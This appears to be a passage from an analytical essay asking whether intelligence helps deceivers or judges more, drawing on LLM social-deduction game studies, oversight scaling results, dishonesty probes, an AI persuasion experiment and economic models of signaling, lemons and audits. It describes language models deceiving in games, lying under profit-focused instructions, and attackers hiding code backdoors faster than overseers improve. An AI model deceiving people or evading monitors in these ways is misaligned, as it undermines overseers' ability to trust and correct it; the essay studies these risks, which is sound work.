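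In *WOLF*, Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025) start from the hypothesis that deception grows faster than detection, and try to measure both one statement at a time. They ran 100 games of Werewolf, a close relative of Mafia, with two werewolves among eight players. After each statement, the speaker privately recorded whether it was deceptive and the other players recorded whether they believed it. The werewolves won 70 games, the villagers won 10, and the other 20 had no winner. But they don't name the model behind the players or compare models of different strength, so their games can't show how quickly either ability grows.

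The speakers' labels are also hard to interpret. Werewolves labelled 56 of their 74 statements deceptive, or 76 per cent, but ordinary villagers, who had no secret role to protect, gave 71 per cent of theirs the same label. (The paper's abstract gives 31 per cent for werewolves, which doesn't match its own table.) Agarwal and colleagues report that when players called a statement deceptive, the speaker's label agreed about 72 per cent of the time, but about 72 per cent of all the judged statements had that label anyway. Their published counts imply a d′ of about 0.3, little better than people achieve with strangers.

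*Game Arena* (2026), a comparison published that September, gives less reason to think that deceivers have pulled ahead. It also uses Werewolf, but it separates each model's contribution to winning as a werewolf from its contribution as a villager, whereas an ordinary rating mixes a player's skill with the luck of being dealt the easier role. The two highest-rated models, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, contributed positively in both roles. A model can therefore be strong at both deceiving and judging, although this ranking doesn't show which ability improved more from one generation to the next.

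*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) comes closest to measuring what premise 4 describes. For several games, it fits lines showing how the deceiver's and overseer's ratings rise with general capability. The slopes of those lines roughly correspond to the exponents *b* and *a* in the used-car model. In a game about backdoors, which are harmful features hidden in code, more capable attackers did much better, but more capable overseers hardly improved. In a debating game, more capable overseers did better, while more capable deceivers gained almost nothing.

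These slopes suggest that premise 4 has no single answer. Exact cancellation would require the two slopes to match in every game, but here they differed sharply in opposite directions. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's results are consistent with this if *Among Us* favours the deceiver, and O'Gara's are if *Hoodwinked* is nearly neutral. Why some settings favour one side still needs to be explained.

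### Why either side might pull ahead

A deceiver chooses what to lie about. Someone selling a car with a failing gearbox can tell the truth about the mileage, which the buyer can check in the register, and lie about how gently the last owner drove. A smarter seller finds more claims that the buyer can't check. The buyer doesn't know which of a seller's many statements is false, and he also has to deal with honest sellers, who will resent his suspicion.

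Honest people can look guilty because they have innocent reasons to keep secrets. In Werewolf, the seer secretly learns one player's role each night and the doctor secretly protects someone. Both are on the villagers' side but have reason to hold things back. In *WOLF*, other players suspected them at least as much as they suspected the werewolves. Suspicion of the seer averaged 57 per cent before he revealed what he had learned and 48.5 per cent afterwards. A deceiver can hide among such people, and the more of them there are, the less a judge learns from someone's evasiveness.

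A deceiver also doesn't have to say anything false. In the games of Among Us that Milkowski and Weninger ran, nearly all the deceptive remarks were vague or evasive. Agarwal and colleagues' table shows that listeners in their games called 57.5 per cent of omissions deceptive but only 40 per cent of fabrications, which contradicts their claim that vagueness was safer than invention. The table covers 129 omissions and 28 fabrications, and the labels are doubtful, so it is still unclear which is safer.

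If Wright and colleagues are right that practice matters, it may favour the deceiver too. A swindler can give the same pitch several hundred times and improve it after every failure, while each victim hears it once. A bank's fraud department is in the opposite position, because it sees thousands of attempts, most of them by amateurs.

On the other side, a lie has to fit every fact that a judge might check, and the truth does so without effort. Suppose a buyer checks *n* facts, each of which has an independent chance *p* of exposing the lie. Then

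chance that the lie survives = (1 − *p*)^*n*

If the buyer checks ten facts and each has a 20 per cent chance of exposing the seller, the lie goes undetected 11 per cent of the time. Suppose everyone now becomes smarter. The buyer thinks of twenty facts to check, and the seller prepares well enough to cut the chance for each fact to 10 per cent. The lie then goes undetected 12 per cent of the time, almost the same as before.

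But if somebody else keeps the records and the seller can't alter them, the chance of exposure stays at 20 per cent per fact, and with twenty facts the lie survives only 1 per cent of the time. If the smarter seller switches to a claim that only two facts bear on, he gets away with it 81 per cent of the time, even if each fact has a 10 per cent chance of exposing him. Both sides can therefore gain a great deal from intelligence, but the judge's gain depends on there being facts to find. The formula also overstates the judge's chances when facts are not independent, since one good forgery can answer several questions at once.

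In most of the games above, players can learn who was in which room and who voted for whom, but almost everything else they have to go on is what other players say. *Lies We Can See* (2026) sets Among Us in a three-dimensional world where agents can also mislead each other by how they move. However, an impostor's story then has to match what others saw the impostor do.

Judges usually do better with time, because a liar's new statements have to agree with the old ones. In *WOLF*, average suspicion of the werewolves rose from about 52 per cent in the early rounds to 62 per cent at the end, while suspicion of villagers stayed near 45 per cent. It also helps to have several judges who can share what they know. In *Hoodwinked*, players who had seen nothing were 22 percentage points more likely to identify the killer after a discussion, because an eyewitness could tell them what had happened.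 A rival who wants to expose the lie helps even more, since he will look for the awkward fact that the audience would have missed. This may be why capable overseers did well at debate. In the backdoor game, by contrast, an attacker can put the flaw anywhere in a long program, and the overseer may have no rival to point it out.

An AI judge may one day gain a further advantage over an AI liar by examining its internal activity. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to recognise dishonesty in the internal activity of Phi-4. Some learned from examples in which the model was told to pretend to be honest or dishonest. In Among Us, the probes usually gave deceptive behaviour a higher score than honest behaviour, and the best did so in 99 per cent of comparisons. However, deceptive behaviour in the game almost always comes from an impostor, so a probe could do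 well partly by recognising the model's role. The drop in accuracy that Cooney and colleagues found when they trained models to conceal things is another reason for caution.

*How private is private information?* points out that natural selection favours both animals that deceive well and animals that spot deception, so evolution gives no clear reason to expect people to be good or bad at detecting lies. AI training could also favour either ability. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's reasoning models had learned to complete tasks, and planning a route to a goal probably helps an impostor more than a crewmate who is waiting for someone else to make a mistake. If developers rewarded models as heavily for catching liars as for completing tasks, the detection ratings might rise too.

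### When only one side is smarter

In the used-car model, making deceivers more capable than judges does harm even when improving both equally has no effect. O'Gara's results allow a rough check of this. The table groups GPT-3 Ada and Curie as the older models and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as the newer ones. Each figure is how often the players banished the killer, averaged over four pairings.

| | Older innocent players | Newer innocent players |
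|---|---|---|
| **Older killer** | 44% | 70% |
| **Newer killer** | 20% | 40% |

When the killer and the players were both older, the banishment rate was 44 per cent. It fell to 20 per cent when only the killer was newer and rose to 70 per cent when only the players were. When both sides were newer, it fell by only four or five points, which could easily be chance because each figure comes from 200 to 400 games. The gap in ability between the two sides therefore mattered about five times as much as their shared level, which is roughly what the model predicts when the exponents are nearly equal.

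That result comes from one game with old models, and the average for the newer pairings hides how poorly GPT-4's innocent players did against GPT-4 killers. Curvo also found evidence to the contrary. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-4o on both sides nearly tripled the share of traitors who survived, though neither side had a more capable model than the other. So we can't assume that raising every agent's ability equally is harmless, but the evidence that gaps in ability do harm is much more consistent.

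The largest study of unequal agents, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), consists of four preregistered experiments on people, with 18,978 conversations. In the main version, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI that was trying to persuade them, and rated the policy again. A comparison group chatted about a nonpolitical topic.

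The AI systems moved opinion by about 13 points more than the unpolitical chat did. Ordinary people moved it by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9 and the best performers from an earlier persuasion tournament by 7.2. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved it by 8.3, even though they had chosen the issues, had been paid to study them in advance and could win up to £1,000. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders exceeded the AI average. Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise for about eight hours with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards, these debaters made 54 per cent more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which was not statistically significant.

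Persuasion is not necessarily deception, since an AI can change someone's mind with true claims. But participants showed little ability to tell whether the claims they heard were true. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Participants felt they had learned just as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones, and the inaccurate claims were about as persuasive. A dishonest persuader in this setting could therefore mix in false claims with almost no penalty. Participants had little reason to check, though, because being wrong about a policy had no consequences for them.

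The AI's advantage in these experiments seems to have come mostly from speed. It wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages of about 55 words and made it wait about 92 seconds before sending each one, it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The number of claims made explained 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness between the groups they compared, while the number of accurate claims explained 75 per cent.

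This matters for the cancelling argument because making a claim takes less time than checking it. A listener as intelligent as the AI could still fall behind if he had to verify 37 claims in 15 minutes. Knowing the subject helped a little, as the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. A listener with his own AI model checking claims as they arrived might do much better, but the experiments didn't test this.

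A capability gap isn't always harmful, because the more capable persuader may be arguing for something good. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 by 21.3 pence. Whether the larger gifts are a gain depends on how good the charity is and whether the claims were true, not on the size of the gap.

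The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers detectably affected a new donation decision about four and a half months later. So a single conversation with a much better persuader does limited lasting damage. Repeated conversations might do more, but these experiments did not test that.

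The harm that a gap in intelligence does to a society depends partly on how many people the smarter agents deal with. If both exponents are 0.75 in the earlier example of the town with 50 failing cars, a seller twice as intelligent as his buyers gets 38 per cent of his failing cars past them, while one only as intelligent as they are gets 31 per cent past them. If the smarter seller owns five of the 50, the town's buyers accept one extra failing car about every three months. If he could handle all 50, they would accept almost four extra a month. A human dealer has limited time, but an AI system can hold any number of conversations at once. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly argue that the supply of human workers has so far held back scams and disinformation.

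However, being more capable than the judge doesn't automatically help a deceiver. When Cooney and colleagues told models to lie, the more capable ones were easier to catch, with correlations of 0.41 to 0.71 between capability and detector accuracy. Those models were not trying to evade detection, though, and models with better control over their written reasoning could become harder to monitor. The smarter agent has an advantage only if it uses its extra ability against the judge. In *DecepEval* (2026), stronger models give in to pressure to deceive less often in some tasks and slightly more often in others.

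The weaker side can also get help. A buyer who can't match a seller's AI could hire one of his own, which would close the gap and leave only the effect of how capable both AIs are. But he would need a reason to trust his AI, since it may understand cars far better than he does and could mislead him as easily as the seller could. Hackenburg and colleagues raise a related worry about politics. If both sides in a campaign use the most capable systems, neither has an advantage, but the companies that build those systems can decide which positions they will argue for. They also suggest that cheap and effective persuasion could help small charities and local campaigners compete with rivals who have always been able to pay for professionals.

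## How costs, checks and records limit deception

A deceiver succeeds only if someone believes him, and the people he deals with usually know he has reasons to mislead them. Knowing this protects them less than one might expect if he also chooses what evidence they see.

### A judge who knows what the prosecutor wants

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. He and the judge both know that 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty. The judge wants only to reach the right verdict and minds convicting an innocent person as much as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but the law requires him to report the results in full.

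With no evidence, the judge would acquit all 100 defendants and be right about 70 of them. After a perfect investigation, she would convict only the 30 who are guilty. The prosecutor gets more convictions from a cruder investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent. That makes 60 people, 30 guilty and 30 innocent. The judge can work out that each is as likely to be guilty as innocent, and she convicts them all.

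The judge now convicts 60 per cent of defendants, even though she knows that 70 per cent are innocent. Out of every 100 defendants, she correctly convicts 30 guilty people and correctly acquits 40 innocent ones, so she is right about 70, the same as before. On average she can't do worse than that, because she could always ignore the investigation and acquit everyone. The prosecutor hasn't deceived her either, in the sense used here, because she correctly believes that half the people she convicts are guilty.

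The judge is right no more often than she was before the investigation, although a perfect investigation would have made her right every time. Because the prosecutor chooses the evidence, he gets all the benefit of the investigation. It also harms the 30 innocent people who are sent to prison.

A naive judge has no such protection, because she accepts any incriminating result without asking how the prosecutor designed the test. He can order a test that incriminates everybody, report the result truthfully and win every case.

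| Investigation | Guilty people convicted | Innocent people convicted | Right verdicts out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Perfect | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Prosecutor's choice, judge understands it | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| Worthless test, naive judge | 30 | 70 | 30 |

A judge between these extremes knows that the test incriminates some innocent people but underestimates how many. If she thinks it is three in seven when it is really five in seven, she convicts 50 innocent people and is right half the time. Real people are probably in this range, especially if, as truth-default theory holds, they don't think about honesty until something makes them suspicious.

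Greater intelligence could therefore raise a naive judge's correct verdicts from 30 to 70. It would not help her further unless she also gained some control over the evidence, for example by ordering her own test or hearing from a defence lawyer who had ordered one.

The prosecutor has to judge the proportions carefully. Robertson extends the example to a loss-averse judge, who finds convicting an innocent person especially painful. Suppose a right verdict is worth 1 to her, acquitting a guilty person is worth 0 and convicting an innocent one is worth −2. She then convicts only if she is at least 75 per cent sure of guilt. The prosecutor can therefore mix only 10 innocent people in with the 30 guilty ones, so the conviction rate falls from 60 to 40 per cent.

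The prosecutor also needs to know how many defendants are guilty. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers an inexperienced prosecutor who doesn't know this, facing a judge who does. If he designs his test for 30 guilty defendants and there are only 25, it flags 25 guilty people and about 32 innocent ones, so the judge acquits everybody. To be safe, he would have to use a more accurate test, which would give the judge some of the benefit.

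So far the prosecutor has had to report honestly. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* drops that rule and studies an official body whose reports are sometimes genuine and sometimes whatever an interested party wants, without the audience knowing which. If the prosecutor can secretly replace the findings in 20 per cent of cases, and the judge knows the percentage, tampering alone incriminates 14 of the 70 innocent defendants. The judge will convict only if the incriminated innocent don't outnumber the 30 guilty, so the official test can incriminate at most 16 more. The prosecutor therefore orders a stricter test and still gets his 60 convictions. If he can tamper with half the cases, he incriminates 35 innocent people, and the judge stops convicting anyone, however strict the official test is.

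Once this prosecutor can deceive in more than 3/7 of cases (43 per cent), greater power to deceive therefore makes him worse off, as long as the judge knows about it. If she doesn't know, each further improvement in his forgeries gains him convictions. The used-car buyer who leaves his cut-off where it was faces the same danger, because he hasn't noticed that the disguises have improved.

### Signals that a cheat can't afford

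People who can't trust what others tell them may still learn from the costs others are willing to bear. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) applies this to employers, who can't see how productive an applicant is before hiring. In its main example, less able people produce 1 and more able people produce 2, and an employer pays each person what she expects that person to produce. A unit of schooling costs a less able person 1 and a more able person 0.5, counting effort and time as well as fees. Schooling teaches nothing useful in the example, so it can only be useful as a signal.

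Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* units of schooling and 1 to everyone else. Qualifying raises pay by 1. It costs a less able person *y*\*, so he won't qualify if *y*\* is above 1. It costs a more able person half of *y*\*, so he will qualify if *y*\* is below 2. Only the more able therefore qualify under any standard between 1 and 2. The cheapest such standard is just above 1 and costs them about 0.5 each.

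Now suppose everyone becomes smarter and schooling costs both groups half as much. A less able person can meet the old standard for 0.5 and gain 1 by doing so, which makes it useless. The standard has to rise to 2 units. These cost the able 0.25 each, and they spend 0.5 in total, exactly as before. More generally, if a unit costs the less able *a*₁ and the able *a*₂,

lowest standard that works = 1/*a*₁

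what the able spend = *a*₂/*a*₁

Schooling becomes easier for everyone, but able people get twice as much of it, so setting themselves apart costs them as much as before. The effects cancel exactly because the two costs fell in the same proportion. The next table shows what happens if they don't.

| Cost per unit, less able | Cost per unit, able | Lowest standard | What the able spend |
|---|---|---|---|
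| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.8 |

In the last row, schooling has become easier for everyone, especially the less able, as might happen if a machine wrote the essays. If schooling became equally costly for both groups, the able would have to spend everything they gained by qualifying, and the signal would stop working.

The cancellation can also fail if not enough schooling is available. Spence points out that a signal works only if people can choose an amount in the right range. Suppose the most advanced degree takes 1.5 units, which separates the groups at the old costs. When the costs halve, a less able person can get the degree at a cost of 0.75, so it no longer separates the groups, and there is no higher degree to replace it. Examinations with a maximum mark have the same weakness.

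Employers also may not settle on the lowest standard that works. Before the costs halve, any standard from 1 to 2 is stable, and the able spend between 0.5 and 1. Afterwards, any standard from 2 to 4 is stable, and the able still spend between 0.5 and 1. Where a society ends up within that range depends largely on its history.

Even the lowest standard may leave everyone worse off, although employers never misjudge an applicant. If half the applicants are able and nobody signals, employers pay everyone 1.5. With signalling, the less able get 1 and the able keep slightly less than 1.5 after paying for school. Autor (2016), in lecture notes on the model, describes this as a market that produces too much information, because the information can be worth less to society than the cost of sending the signal. Spence adds that signals may also help put the right people in the right jobs, a benefit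 his example leaves out.

In a worse case, employers treat anyone with less than 0.4 units as less able, and everybody may get 0.4 units to avoid the stigma. Employers then learn nothing from the qualification, even though everyone has paid for it.

However, the cancellation applies only to the signal. If greater intelligence also doubled what each group produced, to 2 and 4, the less able would get 2 instead of 1. The able would spend 1 on schooling and keep 3, twice as much as before. Schooling would take the same fraction of their pay, but society would be twice as rich.

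### Whether the best fake is the real thing

One reply to the cancelling argument is that, where detection is good enough, the easiest way to look good is to be good. Lee and Yoo's (2013) model in *Job market signaling with human capital investment* supports this, because people in it can make a hard qualification easier to earn only by first investing in human capital, the skills and knowledge that make them productive. In Spence's original example, by contrast, schooling doesn't make anyone more productive.

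The same reasoning applies to used cars. Suppose repairing a failing gearbox costs $600. Thick oil costs $20 and will fool a buyer who only drives round the block. Fooling a buyer who drives for an hour up steep hills is harder and might cost $200. A mechanic who opens the gearbox will accept only sound gears, so the seller has to repair it. Once disguise costs more than repair, even a dishonest seller repairs the gearbox and uses any further cunning to do it more cheaply.

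But intelligence can lower both costs. If it halves the cost of both disguise and repair, sellers choose as they did before, so the outcome depends on the ratio between the two costs, as it does with schooling. Forging a service record mostly takes information, while repairing a gearbox also takes steel and labour. Smarter sellers might therefore cut the cost of forgery by nine-tenths and the cost of repair by only a tenth. The reply holds only if detection improves enough to keep faking more expensive than being good, and detection may not improve that much for claims about the past.

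We can test the reply on a fake that passes inspection only because it works as well as the original. Suppose a counterfeiter packs tablets in Bayer boxes in a country where inspectors analyse every batch of medicine. He would be willing to sell chalk, but it would fail the analysis, so he has to use the right dose of real aspirin. His customers' headaches go away, so the reply is correct on the point that matters most to them.

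The box is still false, and the fake is as good as the original only in what the inspectors test. Buyers who wanted only aspirin have paid Bayer's price when a store brand would have done, and those who also wanted a company that would recall a bad batch and answer for it in court haven't got one.

A fake also has to be good only for as long as people test it. A worn gearbox full of thick oil works about as well as a sound one for twenty minutes. A man who wants people to trust him with their savings may behave impeccably for ten years, being as useful to his partners as an honest man would be, and then leave with the deposits in the eleventh. Whether his partners gain or lose overall depends on how those ten years of service compare with what he takes, so the reply is weakest where somebody can do great harm in a single act.

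Good behavior under these checks is little evidence of good character. The counterfeiter and the patient embezzler behave well because it benefits them, and a society of such people could have high welfare for as long as the checks lasted.

### When nobody can check quality

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) shows how much a society can lose if buyers cannot check what they are buying. The example is again used cars (a lemon, in American slang, is a bad one). In a dollar version of it, the values that a town's car owners place on their cars are spread evenly from $0 to $2,000. Buyers value each car at 50% more than its owner does, so every sale would leave somebody better off. Owners know what their own cars are worth, but buyers know only the average.

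At a price of $1,000, the owners of better cars keep them, and the cars on offer are worth between nothing and $1,000 to their owners. The average car on offer is worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, so buyers refuse to pay $1,000. If the price falls to $750, the owners of the best remaining cars withdraw them, and the average value to a buyer falls to about $560. At every price, the average car on offer is worth only three-quarters of the price to a buyer. No cars sell, and the town loses an average gain of $500 per car.

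Nobody in this example believes anything false. The buyers stay away because they understand what the sellers are doing. Buyers who assumed that the cars on offer were typical would pay $1,000. Each buyer would lose $250 and each seller would gain $500, so the town would be better off with gullible buyers than with clever ones. I would not use this to argue for gullibility, since the buyers would presumably learn, but it does show that people can understand a dishonest market without being able to do anything about it.

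If buyers valued cars at more than twice what owners do, the market would not collapse, and every car would sell. A rough check can also restore much of the trade that a perfect one would. Suppose a public register shows only whether a car is worth more or less than $1,000 to its owner. At a price of $2,000, every owner in the upper half will sell, and buyers get cars worth $2,250 to them on average. Cars in the lower half still don't sell, but the register recovers three-quarters of the lost gains.

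Akerlof concludes that the cost of dishonesty includes the honest trade it drives away as well as the money that cheats take. He also mentions that it makes work for everyone else. He writes that Indian housewives had to pick through rice from the bazaar to remove stones of the same colour and shape as the grains, which someone had added on purpose. Streb and Torrens (2012), in *Honesty, lemons, and symbolic signals*, add that dishonesty makes language less useful, since buyers who expect lies also discount the words of honest sellers.

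Akerlof's examples of remedies are guarantees, brand names, chains and licences. Guarantees and brands don't require buyers to get better at judging quality. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller, who knows the car. A brand lets a disappointed customer retaliate by buying nothing else from the company.

### Audits, penalties and more capable agents

Where a claim has some checkability, a society can also inspect a sample of claims and punish the false ones. A liar who cares only about his own payoff is then better off lying if

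gain from lying > chance of an audit × chance that the audit exposes the lie × penalty

Suppose a liar gains 1 from a false claim, 10 per cent of claims are audited, and an audit has an 80 per cent chance of exposing the lie. Any penalty above 12.5 then deters him. If he becomes clever enough to cut the chance of exposure to 20 per cent, the penalty has to exceed 50, and if he cuts it to zero, no penalty is large enough.

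Han (2026), in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, compares checks of this kind with using more capable agents. In one simulation, agents repeatedly report their observations to a group, but some would benefit from a different decision and may report whatever favours it. Capability here means how reliable the agents' own observations are. With capability at 0.55 and no audits, the group's accuracy was 0.265. Auditing 10 per cent of reports raised it to 0.535. Raising capability to 0.65 without audits increased accuracy only to about 0.40, roughly half the gain from auditing.

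The choice of how large a step in capability to compare with an audit is partly arbitrary, and an audit may cost more or less than a better agent. A more serious limitation for the cancelling argument is that the more capable agents in this simulation observe better but don't lie better. The result shows that an audit can help more than better observation, but it doesn't show that the audit would still work against more skilful liars.

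Han also tried four levels of penalty in a version of the simulation where audits could never recognise a false report. Accuracy rose by 0.00 at every level. This follows from the simulation's design, because the penalty applies only when a false report is exposed. The result is therefore better treated as an illustration of the inequality above than as a discovery.

The liars in these simulations were simple programs. When Han replaced the reporters with Llama and Mistral language models, the models reported honestly in all 2,400 decisions, and Han ended the experiment there under a rule fixed in advance. Because the models never lied, the experiment couldn't show whether audits would deter them from lying. But the models that Onyame and colleagues tested often lied when their instructions put profit first, so Han's result is evidence about this particular task more than about language models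 in general.

Other experiments in the paper used real language models to make decisions from reports that might be wrong. In one, several reports repeated the same tempting error. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters, using reports that had passed a check against the original records, beat an unaided 70-billion-parameter Llama model by 68 percentage points. Taking more samples or a vote doesn't fix the error, because the reports share it. In another experiment, a single report was in the correct format but contradicted the record behind it. Accuracy was 50 points higher when reports were checked against the record than when only their format was checked.

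The advantage of having a rule decide which material to trust can disappear with a strong enough model. In three settings where the models could see the raw material and judge it for themselves, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained nothing from the rule, while DeepSeek V3.2 still gained a lot. There were only ten trials per setting, but the pattern makes sense because a more intelligent model can assess the evidence in front of it without a separate check. It still can't recover information that nobody recorded.

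### Reputations that liars can build

Spence wrote about people who look for work too rarely to build a reputation for signaling honestly. People who deal with each other more often can rely on reputation, but a reputation consists largely of what others say, which a liar can also influence.

Enßlin, Kainz and Bœhm (2021), in *A Reputation Game Simulation*, simulated small groups of agents that talk only about how honest each of them is. Most runs have three agents. One tells the truth 97 per cent of the time, one 80 per cent, and the third lies more often than not. Listeners give more weight to speakers they trust and grow suspicious of claims that differ sharply from what they already believe. Most agents have a 10 per cent chance of "blushing" when they lie, which gives the lie away.

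The third agent's average reputation, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.2 when it lied only some of the time and 0.4 when it lied every time. An occasional liar does worse because it sometimes tells the truth about itself, which badly damages its reputation.

Enßlin and colleagues then gave the constant liar a better model of what the others believed, so it could tailor its lies to their beliefs, but its average reputation hardly changed. Choosing whom to talk to, and about what, mattered more. The highest average reputation came from flattery, which meant telling others, preferably the less honest ones, that they were honest. According to the Max Planck Institute for Astrophysics' summary of this work, *Manipulative communication in humans and machines*, dishonest friends help the flatterer by praising it when they lie.

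Liars who praised themselves to the most trusted agent took a bigger risk. They did no better on average than plain constant liars, but they reached a reputation above 0.95 about ten times as often as those liars and about twice as often as flatterers. When self-praise worked, a trusted agent repeated the liar's claims to everyone else. Some liars came to believe they were honest because so many others said so.

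The most honest agent often did badly. Even when the third agent used no special strategy, the honest agent's reputation averaged about 0.65, with results clustered near 0.93 and 0.33. It contradicted the others more often than any other agent did, and they took the contradictions for lies.

Another set of runs compared different kinds of listener. One agent kept announcing that it was extremely honest, and never blushed. Naive listeners would have believed it at once, and uncritical ones soon did. Critical listeners who distrusted it at first grew more distrustful, but after five rounds their opinion of it began to rise. They judged how suspicious a claim was by comparing it with other recent claims, so repeated outrageous claims came to seem normal. The most sceptical listener's opinion shifted most, because the claims had surprised it most. The effect wore off once the claims were no longer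 new.

When the three listeners could talk honestly among themselves, two were protected because they came to trust each other and distrust the propagandist. They also stopped trusting the third, which fell for the propaganda more than it had without these conversations. When a smart listener took the third's place, it kept track of what others believed and what their lies usually looked like, so it recognised the propaganda and persuaded the other two.

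In these simulations, understanding other minds better did little for a liar's average reputation but helped a listener under attack considerably. That counts slightly against premise 4, but the two results come from different set-ups, the second from a single illustrative run, and none of the simulations made liars and listeners smarter at the same time. Enßlin and colleagues chose the strategies themselves and describe them as exaggerated. The benefits of the special strategies also shrank in groups of four or five.

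The agents also had only blushes, their own behaviour and gossip to check. Each remembered another agent's honesty as two numbers, roughly a count of honest and dishonest statements. An agent could hear its own opinion repeated by someone else and mistake it for new evidence. With a list of who had said what to whom, the others might have noticed that the flatterer told each of them something different.

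A written record has an advantage over a reputation because people can't alter what they have already done. For this reason, Spence counts criminal and service records among what he calls indices, which people can't change, rather than signals, which they can. Streb (2006) suggests that schooling matters most as a signal when people first look for work, and that employers can later rely more on their job performance. People usually have to do a job well to get a good record in it, so a good record is hard to fake.

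Deceivers can also get around records. A clever employee can take credit for a colleague's work before anyone records who did it, and a car dealer with forty complaints against him can close his business and open another under his wife's name. Greater intelligence would help the dealer think of this plan, but it would work only if the registry didn't link the old complaints to the new business.

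## How intelligence affects cooperation apart from deception

A society can go wrong even when nobody is deceived. Farmers who share a well may all know that it is running dry, and each may still draw too much because the others will. So even if better judging and better deceiving cancelled out exactly, intelligence could still improve or damage a society by changing how well its members cooperate openly and what they invent.

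### Cooperating once and cooperating repeatedly

Economists often study open cooperation with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs below come from an experiment in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2016), which appeared in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2019. Each cell shows the row player's earnings.

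| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 48 | 12 |
| **Player defects** | 50 | 25 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, a player earns more by defecting whatever the partner does. Defecting earns 50 instead of 48 if the partner cooperates, and 25 instead of 12 if the partner defects. If both players reason this way, they earn 25 each, when they could have earned 48 each by cooperating. Neither has misjudged or deceived the other, and greater intelligence might only help them see sooner that defecting earns more.

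Repetition changes this because a partner can retaliate. Suppose every round has a 75 per cent chance of leading to another, so players can expect three more on average. Someone who defects against a cooperating partner gains 2 points in that round. If the partner then defects for the rest of the game, the original defector loses 23 points (48 − 25) in each later round, or 69 on average. Cooperating is therefore the better choice, but only with a partner who is also willing to cooperate. Two players who expect each other to defect will both keep defecting.

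Suppose some people in a repeated game always defect, while others start by cooperating and defect only after their partner has done so. If there is a 75 per cent chance of another round, these conditional cooperators do better than the defectors when they make up more than about 16 per cent of the population. If the chance is 50 per cent, the threshold rises to 38 per cent. Two societies with the same payoffs can therefore end up with very different levels of cooperation, depending on what people expect of each other and how reliably they follow their own strategies.

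### Smarter groups of people

Jones (2008), in *Are smarter groups more cooperative?*, pooled repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments run at many universities between 1959 and 2003. Students cooperated 5 to 8 per cent more often for each additional 100 points in their university's average score on the SAT, the American admissions test. The result survived several robustness checks. But universities with high scores differ from others in many ways, including how wealthy their students are, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of intelligence. Jones connects the finding to advice from the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who thought patient and perceptive players would cooperate more.

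Proto and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing students at a single university. They gave the students an intelligence test, invited them back two days later, and put high scorers and low scorers into separate sessions without telling them why. Only one or two of the roughly 100 participants they asked afterwards guessed that intelligence had anything to do with it. In each session, students played repeated prisoner's dilemmas for 45 minutes, with a new partner for every game and a 75 per cent chance after each round that the game would continue.

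Groups of high scorers and groups of low scorers cooperated about equally often in their first five games, but the high scorers eventually cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time and the low scorers about 40 per cent. The high scorers don't seem to have been nicer people, since they gave much the same reasons for cooperating as the low scorers did. When Proto and colleagues cut the chance of another round to 50 per cent, both kinds of group rarely cooperated, except in one unusual session of high scorers.

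Proto and colleagues' main explanation is that less intelligent players more often fail to carry out a strategy that would benefit them. The typical error is to defect just after both players have cooperated, which gains 2 points but puts many more at risk. The researchers compare this error to what psychologists call goal neglect. In one test, people read letters aloud from one side of a list and have to switch sides when they see a minus sign. Those with lower intelligence more often ignore the sign, even though they can state the rule correctly when asked.

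Small differences in error rates can cause large differences in cooperation. Suppose two partners cooperate in the first of four rounds, and after each successful round each has a 2 per cent chance of defecting by mistake. They get through all four rounds without a mistake 89 per cent of the time, but only 53 per cent of the time if each has a 10 per cent chance. These error rates are illustrative, and the actual damage could be greater than in this example, because a partner who has just lost 36 points may retaliate and may also expect less of the next person he meets.

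If this explanation is right, intelligence should matter less in games where breaking an agreement brings no immediate gain. Proto and colleagues tested two such games. In one, both players do best by making the same ambitious choice, and in the other, they have to take turns getting the better result. The high scorers learned to take turns somewhat faster, but both kinds of group kept to an agreement about equally well once they had reached it. In a further game with a short-term temptation, the high scorers again did better. This pattern supports the idea that intelligence helps people resist a small gain that leads to a larger loss later.

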